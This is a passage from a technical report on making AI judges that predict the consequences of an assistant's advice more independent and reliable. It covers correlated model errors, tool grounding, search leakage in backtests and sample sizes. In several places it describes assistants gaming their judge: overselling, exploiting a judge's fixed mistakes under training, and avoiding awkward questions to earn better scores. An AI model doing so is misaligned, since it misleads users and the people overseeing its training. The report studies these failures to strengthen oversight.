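The developer should also repeat each run, since verdicts can vary by chance. If the verdict changes in two of 20 repeats with the real limit, a change in three of 20 with an altered limit is not evidence that the judge is using the tool. As a control, the developer can also alter something irrelevant, such as the lender's reference number, which should leave the verdict unchanged.

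The test should include edits that correct errors as well as edits that introduce them. Somov and colleagues found that models usually followed an edit more readily when it made a correct record wrong than when it made a wrong record correct. A judge could therefore pass a test based only on invented limits and still keep its old verdict when a developer fixes a faulty calculator.

Once a program sets the verdict, altering the field will always change the verdict, so the test has to start with the lender's document. The developer can alter the limit there and check that the new one reaches the right field. If the document lists one limit for single applicants and another for couples, the model may copy the wrong one, and the program will then apply it every time.

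## Whether tools make the judge independent of the assistant

A judge can use accurate tools and still depend on the assistant it scores. If a program takes the lender's limit from the assistant's summary of the document, it will apply the wrong limit whenever the summary misstates it.

"Independent" can mean several things here:

- *Blind prediction*: the simulator predicts the outcome without reading what the assistant wrote.
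- *Uncorrelated errors*: the judge is no more likely to be wrong when the assistant is wrong than when it is right.
- *Protected evidence*: the assistant can't change or select the facts, sources and tool results that the judge uses.

A judge can have blind predictions, independent errors or protected evidence without having the other two. Suppose the assistant and the simulator are copies of one model, which wrongly treats a certain drug as safe with alcohol. Hiding the assistant's answer makes the simulator's prediction blind, but the simulator will still make the same error. A model from another company might avoid that error but take the user's dose from the assistant's summary, so its evidence isn't protected.

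### Hiding the answer from the simulator

Liang and colleagues give the best-developed argument for blind prediction. Their hindsight method is based on the idea that an assistant gains nothing by overselling if its claims can't change the outcome the evaluator sees. A developer can keep those claims from affecting the outcome by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt.

The conversation should still affect the outcome, but only through what the user does. A false claim about 8K resolution may persuade a customer to buy a television, but it shouldn't change the resolution the simulator gives the television.

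Liang and colleagues tested this by using the assistant's own model as the simulator. After PPO training, Llama-2-7B reached a true utility of 0.12 with this simulator, 0.18 with the much larger Llama-3.1-70B as the simulator, and −0.71 with immediate feedback. The smaller simulator achieved about 93% of the larger simulator's improvement over immediate feedback, and the gap of 0.06 between the two simulators is not much larger than the reported margins (0.041 and 0.025).

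This is good evidence that a simulator doesn't have to be a different or stronger model to reduce the reward for overselling, at least in a simulated shop. It doesn't establish that the simulator's errors were uncorrelated with the assistant's, because average utility can't show whether both were wrong in the same cases, and nobody measured the overlap. The product facts also probably came from a table, which would have left the model few chances to pass on its own false beliefs. The evaluator still read the dialogue before rating it, so only the predicted outcome could be blind.

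The argument establishes only that the simulator's mistakes don't depend on the assistant's wording, which is weaker than full independence. The two models can still make the same mistakes if they learned from the same text. Training can also teach the assistant to exploit a mistake that never changes. If the simulator always predicts that a useless supplement will cure insomnia, an assistant that sometimes recommends it will earn more reward for those answers, and PPO will make the recommendation more common.

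Hindsight didn't fully protect the evidence from the assistant's influence either. In the dishwasher example, the assistant couldn't alter the facts about the item bought, but by steering the purchase it determined which facts the evaluator saw.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. It counted only the questions that both models got wrong, because accurate models will agree on right answers anyway. Among 71 models on the public Helm leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, pairs did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

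Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but only by about two percentage points on Helm and seven on Hugging Face. Both figures are adjusted for accuracy, and the Hugging Face figure is also adjusted for shared design. The more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong.

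These overlaps distort judging. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each company as an answer key for all the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong. A developer who uses a strong judge to train a weaker assistant will probably see the first error, which rewards the assistant for mistakes it shares with the judge.

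Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. They call it CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each picked according to its own probabilities, averaged over all the questions. Chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models give the right answer average probabilities of a and b, and each question has k options, it is

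a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b) / (k − 1).

For two models with 80% accuracy on questions with four options, this is 0.64 + 0.04/3 ≈ 0.653. If their observed agreement is 0.75, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.28. A value of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum.

Nine models then judged free-text answers from 39 models without using an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and after controlling for accuracy the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar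 mistakes. This evidence is correlational, because nobody has made a model less similar to a judge while keeping its ability the same.

Those experiments used older models, but a study from autumn 2026 found a similar pattern in judges of different designs. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning, with three language-model judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The comparison used essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already marked.

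One decision model, Jev, made 84 especially confident mistakes across seven sets of texts. The language models repeated Jev's answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the confident mistakes of the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Larger models from the same three companies repeated the mistakes only slightly less often, in 94.8% of verdicts for Jev and 79.8% for Decider. Sending a decision model's less certain verdicts to a language model therefore added little. With the three original language models, this approach beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the cut-off.

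Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. Jev made 72 confident mistakes on texts that several people had marked, and those people had disagreed with each other on 62 of them. The raters may also have followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out. An OpenAI model closely related to GPT-5.6 Luna had labelled some of the Decider's training data, and models from different companies can acquire the same mistakes this way.

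### Shared errors in forecasts

Predicting consequences is closer to forecasting than to marking essays, and forecasts from different models are also very similar. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 events without searching, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77.

That figure overstates the problem because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose two forecasters know nothing about the events and independently give probabilities that vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points. If half the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of 0.25/0.26 ≈ 0.96. The direction of the errors is better evidence. All three models put the chance of "yes" too high on average, by 7 to 14 percentage points, so consulting a second company's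 model would not have removed the bias.

In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts from seven more recent models for all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup. The models' probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943. Averaging all seven forecasts improved the Brier score by only 0.0047 over the average single model, whereas web search improved it by 0.023. (With three possible results per match, their score runs from 0 to 2.) A developer would therefore have gained more here from giving one model web search than from averaging its forecasts with those of six others. Similar forecasts aren't necessarily wrong, though, since one of the models with search did as well as the bookmakers' odds.

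Repeating the same judge adds even less. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* reports a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of agents running on the same model. Its ten agents were therefore worth about 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4 independent forecasters.

A judge from the assistant's own model family doesn't always distort the results, though. In *User as Code* (2026), a Gemini model both wrote and judged answers to questions about long conversations, and Claude Opus 4.7 then judged the same answers. On one of the two test sets, the judges' agreement beyond chance was between 0.89 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect, and the ranking of the compared systems stayed the same. Those questions have known answers, so a judge has less reason to rely on its own beliefs than when it predicts how a career change will turn out, which has no known answer.

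### Where dependence re-enters a judge with tools

A calculator can make the judge more independent of the assistant because it does not rely on a language model's beliefs. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes a system of investment agents, gives this reason for combining language models with conventional optimisation programs. It argues that the risk of correlated errors then lies mainly in the language models that judge the programs' results. The argument is sensible but untested. A consequence judge also uses language models to choose the tool and fill in its inputs, so correlated errors can enter before the tool runs.

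The notes of the 72-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, discussed earlier, mention a mini-stroke (TIA) in 2019. An assistant might overlook that line, tell her that she has never had a stroke or TIA, and advise her to take aspirin instead of an anticoagulant. The judge has a correct program for the stroke score, but could still go wrong at every other step.

| Step | How the assistant's mistake could return |
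|---|---|
| Listing the outcomes | The assistant discussed only bleeding, so the judge leaves out strokes |
| Wording the search | The judge searches for "benefits of aspirin" and never looks for comparisons with anticoagulants |
| Extracting the inputs | The judge copies "no earlier stroke or TIA" from the assistant, or misses the same line in the notes |
| Choosing the calculator | The assistant mentioned a bleeding score, so the judge runs only that one |
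| Reading web sources | Both models rely on the same outdated page |
| Interpreting the result | Both models treat a 4.8% yearly risk of stroke as too low to matter |

Hiding the assistant's answer from the judge would prevent those of these errors that come from copying. Others happen because two similar models read the same material in the same way, so a judge that hasn't seen the answer can still miss the line about the TIA, find the same outdated page or dismiss the same risk.

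Search can even make models more alike in what they consider. In the World Cup forecasts, web access increased how often the models mentioned recent form by 68 percentage points, betting odds by 60, and injuries or line-ups by 53. All seven models shifted in the same direction. Shared sources help when they are right, but in the question about the Trump coin, the same evidence misled all eight models.

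A second calculator may not be an independent check either. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) found that the models research groups used to forecast COVID-19 cases fell into a few clusters, and that errors within a cluster often had correlations above 0.95. The two versions of the stroke score are nearly identical, so running both would tell the judge almost nothing about whether either suits this woman.

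The assistant can influence the evidence without writing anything false or intending to deceive. If it never asks about earlier strokes, the conversation won't contain an answer, and a careless judge may enter "no". Traces left by a software agent misled the judge built by Sun and colleagues, and advice can leave traces too. People may post an assistant's answers online, where the judge's search engine later finds them, or a developer may add the assistant's past users to the store of cases. If conversations with fewer awkward questions earn better scores, training will tend to produce an assistant that asks fewer of them.

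### A more accurate judge with the same relative dependence

A tool can improve a judge without making its errors more independent of the assistant's, as an example with 1,000 pieces of advice shows. Suppose the assistant and the judge are each wrong in 200 cases. Both are wrong in 120 cases, and the judge's other 80 errors occur where the assistant is right. The judge's error rate is therefore 60% where the assistant is wrong, three times its overall rate of 20%. If their errors were independent, the two rates would be equal.

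Now suppose a tool applies to a random half of the cases and fixes 75% of the judge's errors there. It removes 0.5 × 75% = 37.5% of the errors in every group. The judge's overall error rate falls from 20% to 12.5%, and its error rate where the assistant is wrong falls from 60% to 37.5%, which is still three times the overall rate.

| | Judge wrong overall | Where the assistant is wrong | Where the assistant is right | Ratio |
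|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 20% | 60% | 10% | 3.0 |
| Tool fixes errors at random | 12.5% | 37.5% | 6.25% | 3.0 |
| Tool fixes errors mostly where the assistant is right | 12.5% | 52.5% | 2.5% | 4.2 |
| Tool fixes errors only where the assistant is wrong | 12.5% | 22.5% | 10% | 1.8 |

The ratio compares the second column with the first. In the last two rows, the tool again removes 75 errors, so the judge's overall accuracy is the same, but its dependence on the assistant is very different. A developer who measures only accuracy can't detect this difference.

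The situation in the third row is possible because assistants now have tools too. If the assistant used the same loan calculator as the judge, its advice will usually be right where the calculator applies. Its remaining mistakes will be in cases where the calculator can't help the judge either. The situation in the last row is more likely when the judge has information the assistant lacked, such as a bank statement or a newer official notice.

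Whether the tool in the second row made the judge more independent depends partly on the measure. The ratio didn't change, but the correlation between the two models' errors fell from 0.50 to 0.38. If a judge's error means approving bad advice or rejecting good advice, the judge also improved in practice, because it now approves 75 pieces of bad advice instead of 120.

But dependence still leads the judge to approve more bad advice. A judge with no tools and independent errors, wrong 20% of the time, would approve only 40 pieces of bad advice, though it would reject 160 pieces of good advice, compared with 50 for the judge with the tool. For training, approving bad advice is often the more serious error, because the assistant learns to repeat it.

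Tools make the judge only partly independent of the assistant. The arithmetic is independent. The whole calculation is too if the assistant couldn't affect the source of its inputs and someone chose the calculator in advance. A prediction based on the calculation still needs separate evidence.

### Taking inputs from records

A judge can take facts about the user from a bank statement, hospital record or lender's offer instead of the assistant's account. If no record exists, it can use the user's own messages. Both methods keep the assistant's wording from affecting the evidence.

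The evidence that outside inputs improve accuracy is fairly good. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) produced judges with high error rates, without changing the models, by removing the reference answers from their prompts so that they had to solve each problem themselves. Starting the simulated WebShop from real search results also helped. Neither experiment measured whether the judge's errors became less correlated with those of the model it judged.

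Records will help most when the assistant didn't have them or misread them. If both models read the same long notes, the judge may miss the same sentence that the assistant missed. A hospital's coded list of diagnoses would be safer than free text for finding the TIA, as long as the clinic had entered it.

### Writing queries without seeing the answer

A judge still needs the assistant's recommendation to predict its consequences. A developer can give the query writer the recommended action, such as "take aspirin instead of an anticoagulant", and the user's records, but leave out the assistant's reasons and citations. A fixed template can then use the same words to request evidence for the action and for its main alternative. The step that extracts the action must remove persuasive phrases, such as "the safer option".

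The argument for blind prediction and the rule of listing outcomes before the judge sees the advice both imply that the judge should write its search queries without seeing the assistant's answer. This takes little extra work, but the direct evidence for it is limited. The own-model test supports keeping the assistant's claims out of the predicted outcome, but its simulator wrote no search queries, and no experiment described here compares queries written with and without seeing the answer.

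The judge could also look for different sources from the assistant's. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which agents followed one another less when each received different evidence. The survey recommends that researchers report how much the evidence overlaps as well as how different the models are. A judge could first search without the pages the assistant cited, then read those pages. Excluding them altogether would be a mistake if one were the official guidance.

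### Using a different model family

Of these measures, changing the model has the most direct evidence. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models as solvers and checkers on nine sets of problems. They define verifier gain as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers a checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 points.

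The gain from checking was smallest when a model checked its own answers, larger when it checked those of other models in its family, and largest when it checked those of models from other families. The more a checker's solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. However, gains were greater for mathematics and logic than for factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. A prediction about a drug or a tenancy often depends on recalling facts, so a judge from another family may still need retrieval.

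Mixing models also helped somewhat in smaller experiments. *X-Coder* (2026) used votes among four solutions to work out the correct outputs for programming tests. Taking two solutions from each of two model families, instead of four from one, raised accuracy by 2.64 points.

Whether models come from different companies is a poor guide to how much they differ. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts from five models that received the same research on 113 questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5, from three different companies, made similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and a fine-tuned open model differed more. The best combination of five forecasts scored about 1.7 points lower when Grok 4 was excluded, on a scale where a constant 50% forecast scores 0 and a perfect one 100. It scored less than 0.1 points lower when either GPT-5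 or Gemini 3 Pro was excluded, although Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself. The paper reports no margins of error, so the order of these effects is more reliable than their sizes.

A developer should therefore test candidate judges on cases with known outcomes and measure how often each one is wrong on the cases the assistant gets wrong. The judge also has to be accurate, since one that answered at random would differ greatly from the assistant but be useless. For the woman with atrial fibrillation, a second model that reliably finds the TIA in her notes is more useful than one that disagrees with the assistant more often.

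## Testing whether grounding helped

Suppose a developer gives a judge a search engine and a bank's risk model, then compares how accurately it predicts the effects of debt advice with and without these tools. If the difference is small, the tools may be useless, the judge may be giving them the wrong inputs, or it may be ignoring good results.

### Four versions of the same judge

To find out which, the developer can run the same model on the same cases in four versions. In this invented example, each version predicts whether a borrower will miss a payment in the next six months.

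| Version | What produces the forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | The judge, with the conversation and the borrower's records | 0.210 |
| Tools available | The same judge, which can also call the tools | 0.190 |
| Correct results supplied | The same judge, with tool results and passages that a person has checked | 0.165 |
| Tool output alone | The risk model, with correct inputs and no language model | 0.170 |

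Giving this judge the tools improves its score by 0.020, and supplying the correct results adds another 0.025. The judge misses that further improvement when it doesn't call a tool, enters wrong inputs or fails to find the right document, so better extraction and retrieval could more than double the gain from the tools. With correct results, the judge beats the risk model alone by only 0.005, so the language model's own reasoning and prose contribute very little. If the risk model alone had scored better, the language model's contribution would be making the forecasts worse.

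If correct tool results barely help, the developer can alter one, as with the lender's limit, to check whether the model's verdict depends on the tool's output at all.

The fourth version needs a tool that produces a forecast. A loan calculator returns a payment, so the developer has to add a fixed rule, fitted on other cases, that turns payments into probabilities. The result can also depend on which questions are used. On heavily traded markets, Alur and colleagues got the best forecasts by averaging their system's forecast with the market price, but on ForecastBench's market questions, including the price didn't improve the forecasts.

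Researchers don't seem to have run all four versions on a judge of advice. The closest experiment is in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which studied agents that answer questions from a database. One tool translated the agent's requests into database queries, and its output was also the only place where the agent could see the real names of the tables and columns.

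With Gemini 3.1 Pro on one group of databases, removing this tool lowered the success rate by 6.6 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers then replaced the tool with a lookup that supplied the names but translated nothing. The success rate with the lookup was 24.9 points higher than with neither tool and 18.3 points higher than with the translator. The names helped a lot and the translation did harm, but the usual comparison of results with and without the tool showed only the small net effect.

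Running searches might distract a judge even if the search results help it. To check, the developer can save the results of the judge's own tool calls and paste them into the prompt of a judge without tools. If that judge does better than the one with tools, the problem is in operating the tools.

The choice of cases also affects how much grounding appears to help. When Khoeurn and colleagues replaced the names with meaningless codes, Gemini's success rate without the translator fell from 76.8% to 22.2%, because Gemini could no longer guess them. Similarly, a test based on well-known medical guidelines, which the model may remember, would understate how much retrieval helps with a tenant's private lease.

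Some test cases should need no tool. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six older models easy questions with and without a related but unnecessary tool. Correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5% when the tool was available. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's correct answers fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. It could name an anemometer without a weather tool, but with one it replied that it could only provide weather information. Two of the six models were almost unaffected, so a developer has to test the particular model.

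### Why search makes leakage worse

The effects of debt advice take months or years to appear, so a developer usually tests the judge on past cases, which is called backtesting. The judge should have access only to information that was available when the person received the advice. *Leakage* occurs when later information reaches the judge.

A model may remember an outcome from training. This also helps the judge without tools, which leaves less for the tools to add and can make grounding look less useful than it is. When search results leak the outcome, they help only the versions that use retrieved pages, so they inflate the difference the developer wants to measure. Hand-picked passages can also leak the outcome if the person choosing them knows what happened.

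*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, February 2026) audited the date filters of two search engines. The researchers retrieved roughly 100 pages for each of about 390 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with the filters set to return only pages from before the question opened.

| Questions with at least one page that contained | Google | DuckDuckGo |
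|---|---|---|
| Major information from after the cutoff | 71% | 81% |
| The answer itself | 41% | 55% |

They then gave pages to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, for 93 questions on which Google had returned the answer. Its Brier score was 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with strongly leaking ones. A developer who trusted the date filter could conclude that search had more than halved the error, when the clean pages had barely reduced it.

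The effect would probably be smaller in an ordinary backtest. The researchers chose questions with known leaks and showed the leaking pages separately, whereas a normal search mixes them with clean ones. The same model rated the leaks and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages the same way both times.

Later information got past the filters by four routes:

- Updated pages. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
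- Related content. A 2016 article was clean, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.
- Missing events. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which suggested that none had happened.
- Wrong dates. A page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

The ranking of search results can leak later information even when the text of the pages has not changed. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for "wuhan" with a cutoff of December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only later. The choice of questions can also give answers away. If a developer in 2025 includes only questions with known answers, a model asked whether Queen Elizabeth would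 live to 100 can infer that she did not, since she would have reached that age in 2026.

Private records can also reveal the outcome. A hospital file exported today may include a clinic visit that took place after the stroke the judge is supposed to predict, and a bank's current record may already mark the loan as "in arrears".

### Keeping later information out

The safest remedy is a frozen archive, a collection of documents saved before the forecast date. Goel and colleagues built theirs from 7.36 million news articles after finding faults in a commercial search service's date filter. FABENCH, described earlier, adds screened web pages to such an archive. For personal advice, the archive should also contain the user's records as they stood on the forecast date. An archive can't return a document that nobody saved, so searching it may find less than a live search would.

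Developers who need the live web can use several filters. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) filters by date, screens pages with a language model, and blocks addresses that could reveal the answer. The filter in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) uses each question's known answer to help spot leaks. But Wang and colleagues point out that it also withheld a legitimate prediction of an award nomination that turned out to be right.

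Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, look for leaks in the model's reasoning. They split the reasons for a forecast into single claims, find out when each became publicly known, and estimate how much each one moved the forecast. That influence is the claim's Shapley value, its average effect when added to different combinations of the other claims. The leakage measure is

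(total influence of leaked claims) / (total influence of all claims),

ignoring whether each claim pushed the forecast up or down. If three claims have influences of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 and only the largest leaked, leakage is 60%.

Their forecasting system, TimeSPEC, applies the date check before it answers:

1. A model searches with a date filter and drafts a forecast with reasons.
2. A checker extracts the claims and rejects any that became known too late.
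3. If it rejects some, the system runs different searches, drafts new reasons and checks those.
4. A model writes the final forecast from the question and the accepted claims.

For three models, adding date-filtered search raised leakage by a factor of 2.5 to 4.7. For Qwen3.5-35B, it rose from 5.2% to 13.1%. TimeSPEC cut these levels by 83–89%, but Brier scores worsened by 0.003 to 0.015. On newer questions, whose outcomes the models couldn't have memorised, leakage was 16.7–18.5% with ordinary search and still 2.7–4.2% with TimeSPEC.

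How much the leaks matter depends on the task. In one test, Qwen3.5-35B had to rank shares by their returns in the first half of 2020, using only what people knew in December 2019. With ordinary date-filtered search, leaked claims had 73% of the influence on its ranking, and the model scored 0.724, where random ranking averages 0.5. TimeSPEC lowered the score to 0.613. On Supreme Court cases, which depend more on older law, the score fell only from 0.835 to 0.818.

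TimeSPEC can reject only the claims that a model writes down, so a remembered outcome can still influence the final probability. TimeSPEC also changes the judge being tested, so a developer who uses it should apply the same claim check to every version that contains a language model.

### Adjusting for remembered outcomes

To check whether a model is remembering outcomes instead of predicting them, researchers usually test whether it does better on events before its training cutoff than on later ones. In August 2026, Zhang and Stadie showed in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this test is unreliable. They gave five leading models only questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, and four still did significantly better on the older questions. A model's training data legitimately covers more of the period just before an event when the event is close to the cutoff. Zhang and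 Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone aren't enough to distinguish this advantage from remembered outcomes.

An outside reference can. If the cutoff date is known, a sudden jump in error at that date suggests memory, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. The other option is a control model that never saw any of the outcomes:

inflation = (rise in the tested model's error after the cutoff) − (rise in the control's error)

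adjusted Brier score = measured Brier score + inflation.

Suppose the tested model's Brier score is 0.17 for events before its cutoff and 0.22 for events after it, while the control's scores are 0.19 and 0.22. The tested model's score worsens by 0.05 and the control's by 0.03, so the estimated inflation is 0.02. Adding this to 0.17 gives an adjusted score of 0.19 for the older events. This method works only if the control's legitimate knowledge becomes outdated in the same way as the tested model's. For one model, the estimated inflation was not significant with a well-matched control, but it rose to 0.055 with GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much weaker control.

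Even a vague memory of the outcome can distort a score. If it raises the forecast for an event that happened from 50% to 75%, which is halfway to 100%, the squared error falls by three quarters, from 0.25 to 0.0625.

The method assumes a model without retrieval, so it can correct the score of the judge without tools but can't correct for leaks through search. To avoid those leaks, the developer needs an archive or a live test, in which the judge records its predictions before anyone knows the outcome. A live test also helps check the backtest. According to *FinForesight* (2026), a benchmark for financial forecasting, it remains unclear whether controlled backtests reflect live performance across financial tasks.

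### How many cases the test needs

Since every version forecasts the same cases, the developer can subtract one version's squared error from another's on each case and average the differences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of cases, which for one run per case comes to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d².

Here d is the smallest gain worth detecting and s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. The figure 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of that size. For a gain of 0.02 and an assumed standard deviation of 0.15,

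n = 7.84 × 0.0225 / 0.0004 = 441.

The developer should run a small pilot to estimate s. Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of cases needed, so detecting the 0.005 gain from prose shown in the first table would take about 7,000 cases. A test with 440 cases could show that the tools helped but not whether the prose did.

Misreading the results of a generic sample-size calculator when planning a paired test can leave the test with too few cases. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives an example with right-or-wrong answers in which making this mistake with several common tools leads to half the required 1,028 cases.

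The formula also assumes independent cases. If 50 borrowers worked at a factory that closed, their missed payments are closer to one event than to 50. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test, so the test would need nine times as many questions for the same precision.

*Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of this problem. It compares a numerical model with the same model plus information that a language model extracted from market notices. The final test had 30,720 forecasts for each time horizon, but only five price spikes began during it, on three separate days. For forecasts 24 hours ahead, the notices improved the Brier score by an estimated 0.37%, with a 95% confidence interval from −9.74% to 1.39%, so the test doesn't show whether they helped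 or hurt. In an earlier and much larger backtest, the notices did help at 24 hours, but simple fixed rules for reading them worked almost as well as the language model. A developer should therefore also compare the judge's extraction with a simple program where one is possible.

Repeated runs help when the judge's answers vary by chance, but they don't make up for having too few borrowers. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, averaging ten answers to each question instead of using one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

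### Choosing a measure

| What the developer wants to know | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How close are the predictions to what happened? | Brier score | It can improve without changing which advice wins |
| Do 10% risks come true 10% of the time? | Calibration error | Giving everyone the average risk scores perfectly |
| Does the judge prefer the better advice? | Agreement with choices known to be better | Training may produce different choices |
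| Are users better off? | Real outcomes with an assistant trained on the scores | It is slow and expensive |

Decisions that depend on the size of a risk need good calibration, which accuracy doesn't guarantee. In FABENCH, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored within one point of each other on the Brier Index, but the average gap between their stated probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.110 for Opus and 0.058 for Astra.

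For training with DPO, agreement on which advice is better matters more than accuracy or calibration. Suppose a judge estimates a 40% risk of default with refinancing and 35% with a spending plan, and a risk model lowers these to 25% and 20%. If the lower figures are right, accuracy and calibration both improve, but the spending plan still has the lower risk, so the preference used for DPO doesn't change.

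Better agreement may not produce a better assistant either. The test pairs come from before training, and the assistant may later learn to give advice that the judge overrates, as happened with the fixed records in LM2LM. The most direct test is to train two copies of the assistant, one with each judge, and compare what happens to their users. Liang and colleagues compared immediate and hindsight ratings this way in their simulated shop. There is little comparable evidence for judges with and without tools.

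An intermediate test that takes less work is to act on the predictions. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports the accuracy of each model's forecasts and the return from betting on them at market prices. A developer could similarly have each version of the judge choose between two loans and compare the costs, but only if the cost of the rejected loan can be calculated.

### Whether the gain is worth the cost

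Tools can make a judge much more expensive to run while improving it only slightly. In *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose faults in computer systems, agents with a full set of tools scored 3.4 percentage points higher than agents with only the highest-level tools, but used 4.2 times as many tokens. If a plain judgement cost one cent and a grounded one cost 4.2 times as much, a million judgements would cost $42,000 instead of $10,000.

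The developer should also test a judge without tools on the same budget, which could pay for a stronger model or longer reasoning. If the judge with tools still does better, it can save money by calling a tool only when the result might change the score. For example, if one loan is cheaper at every plausible interest rate, looking up the exact rate won't change which loan the judge prefers.
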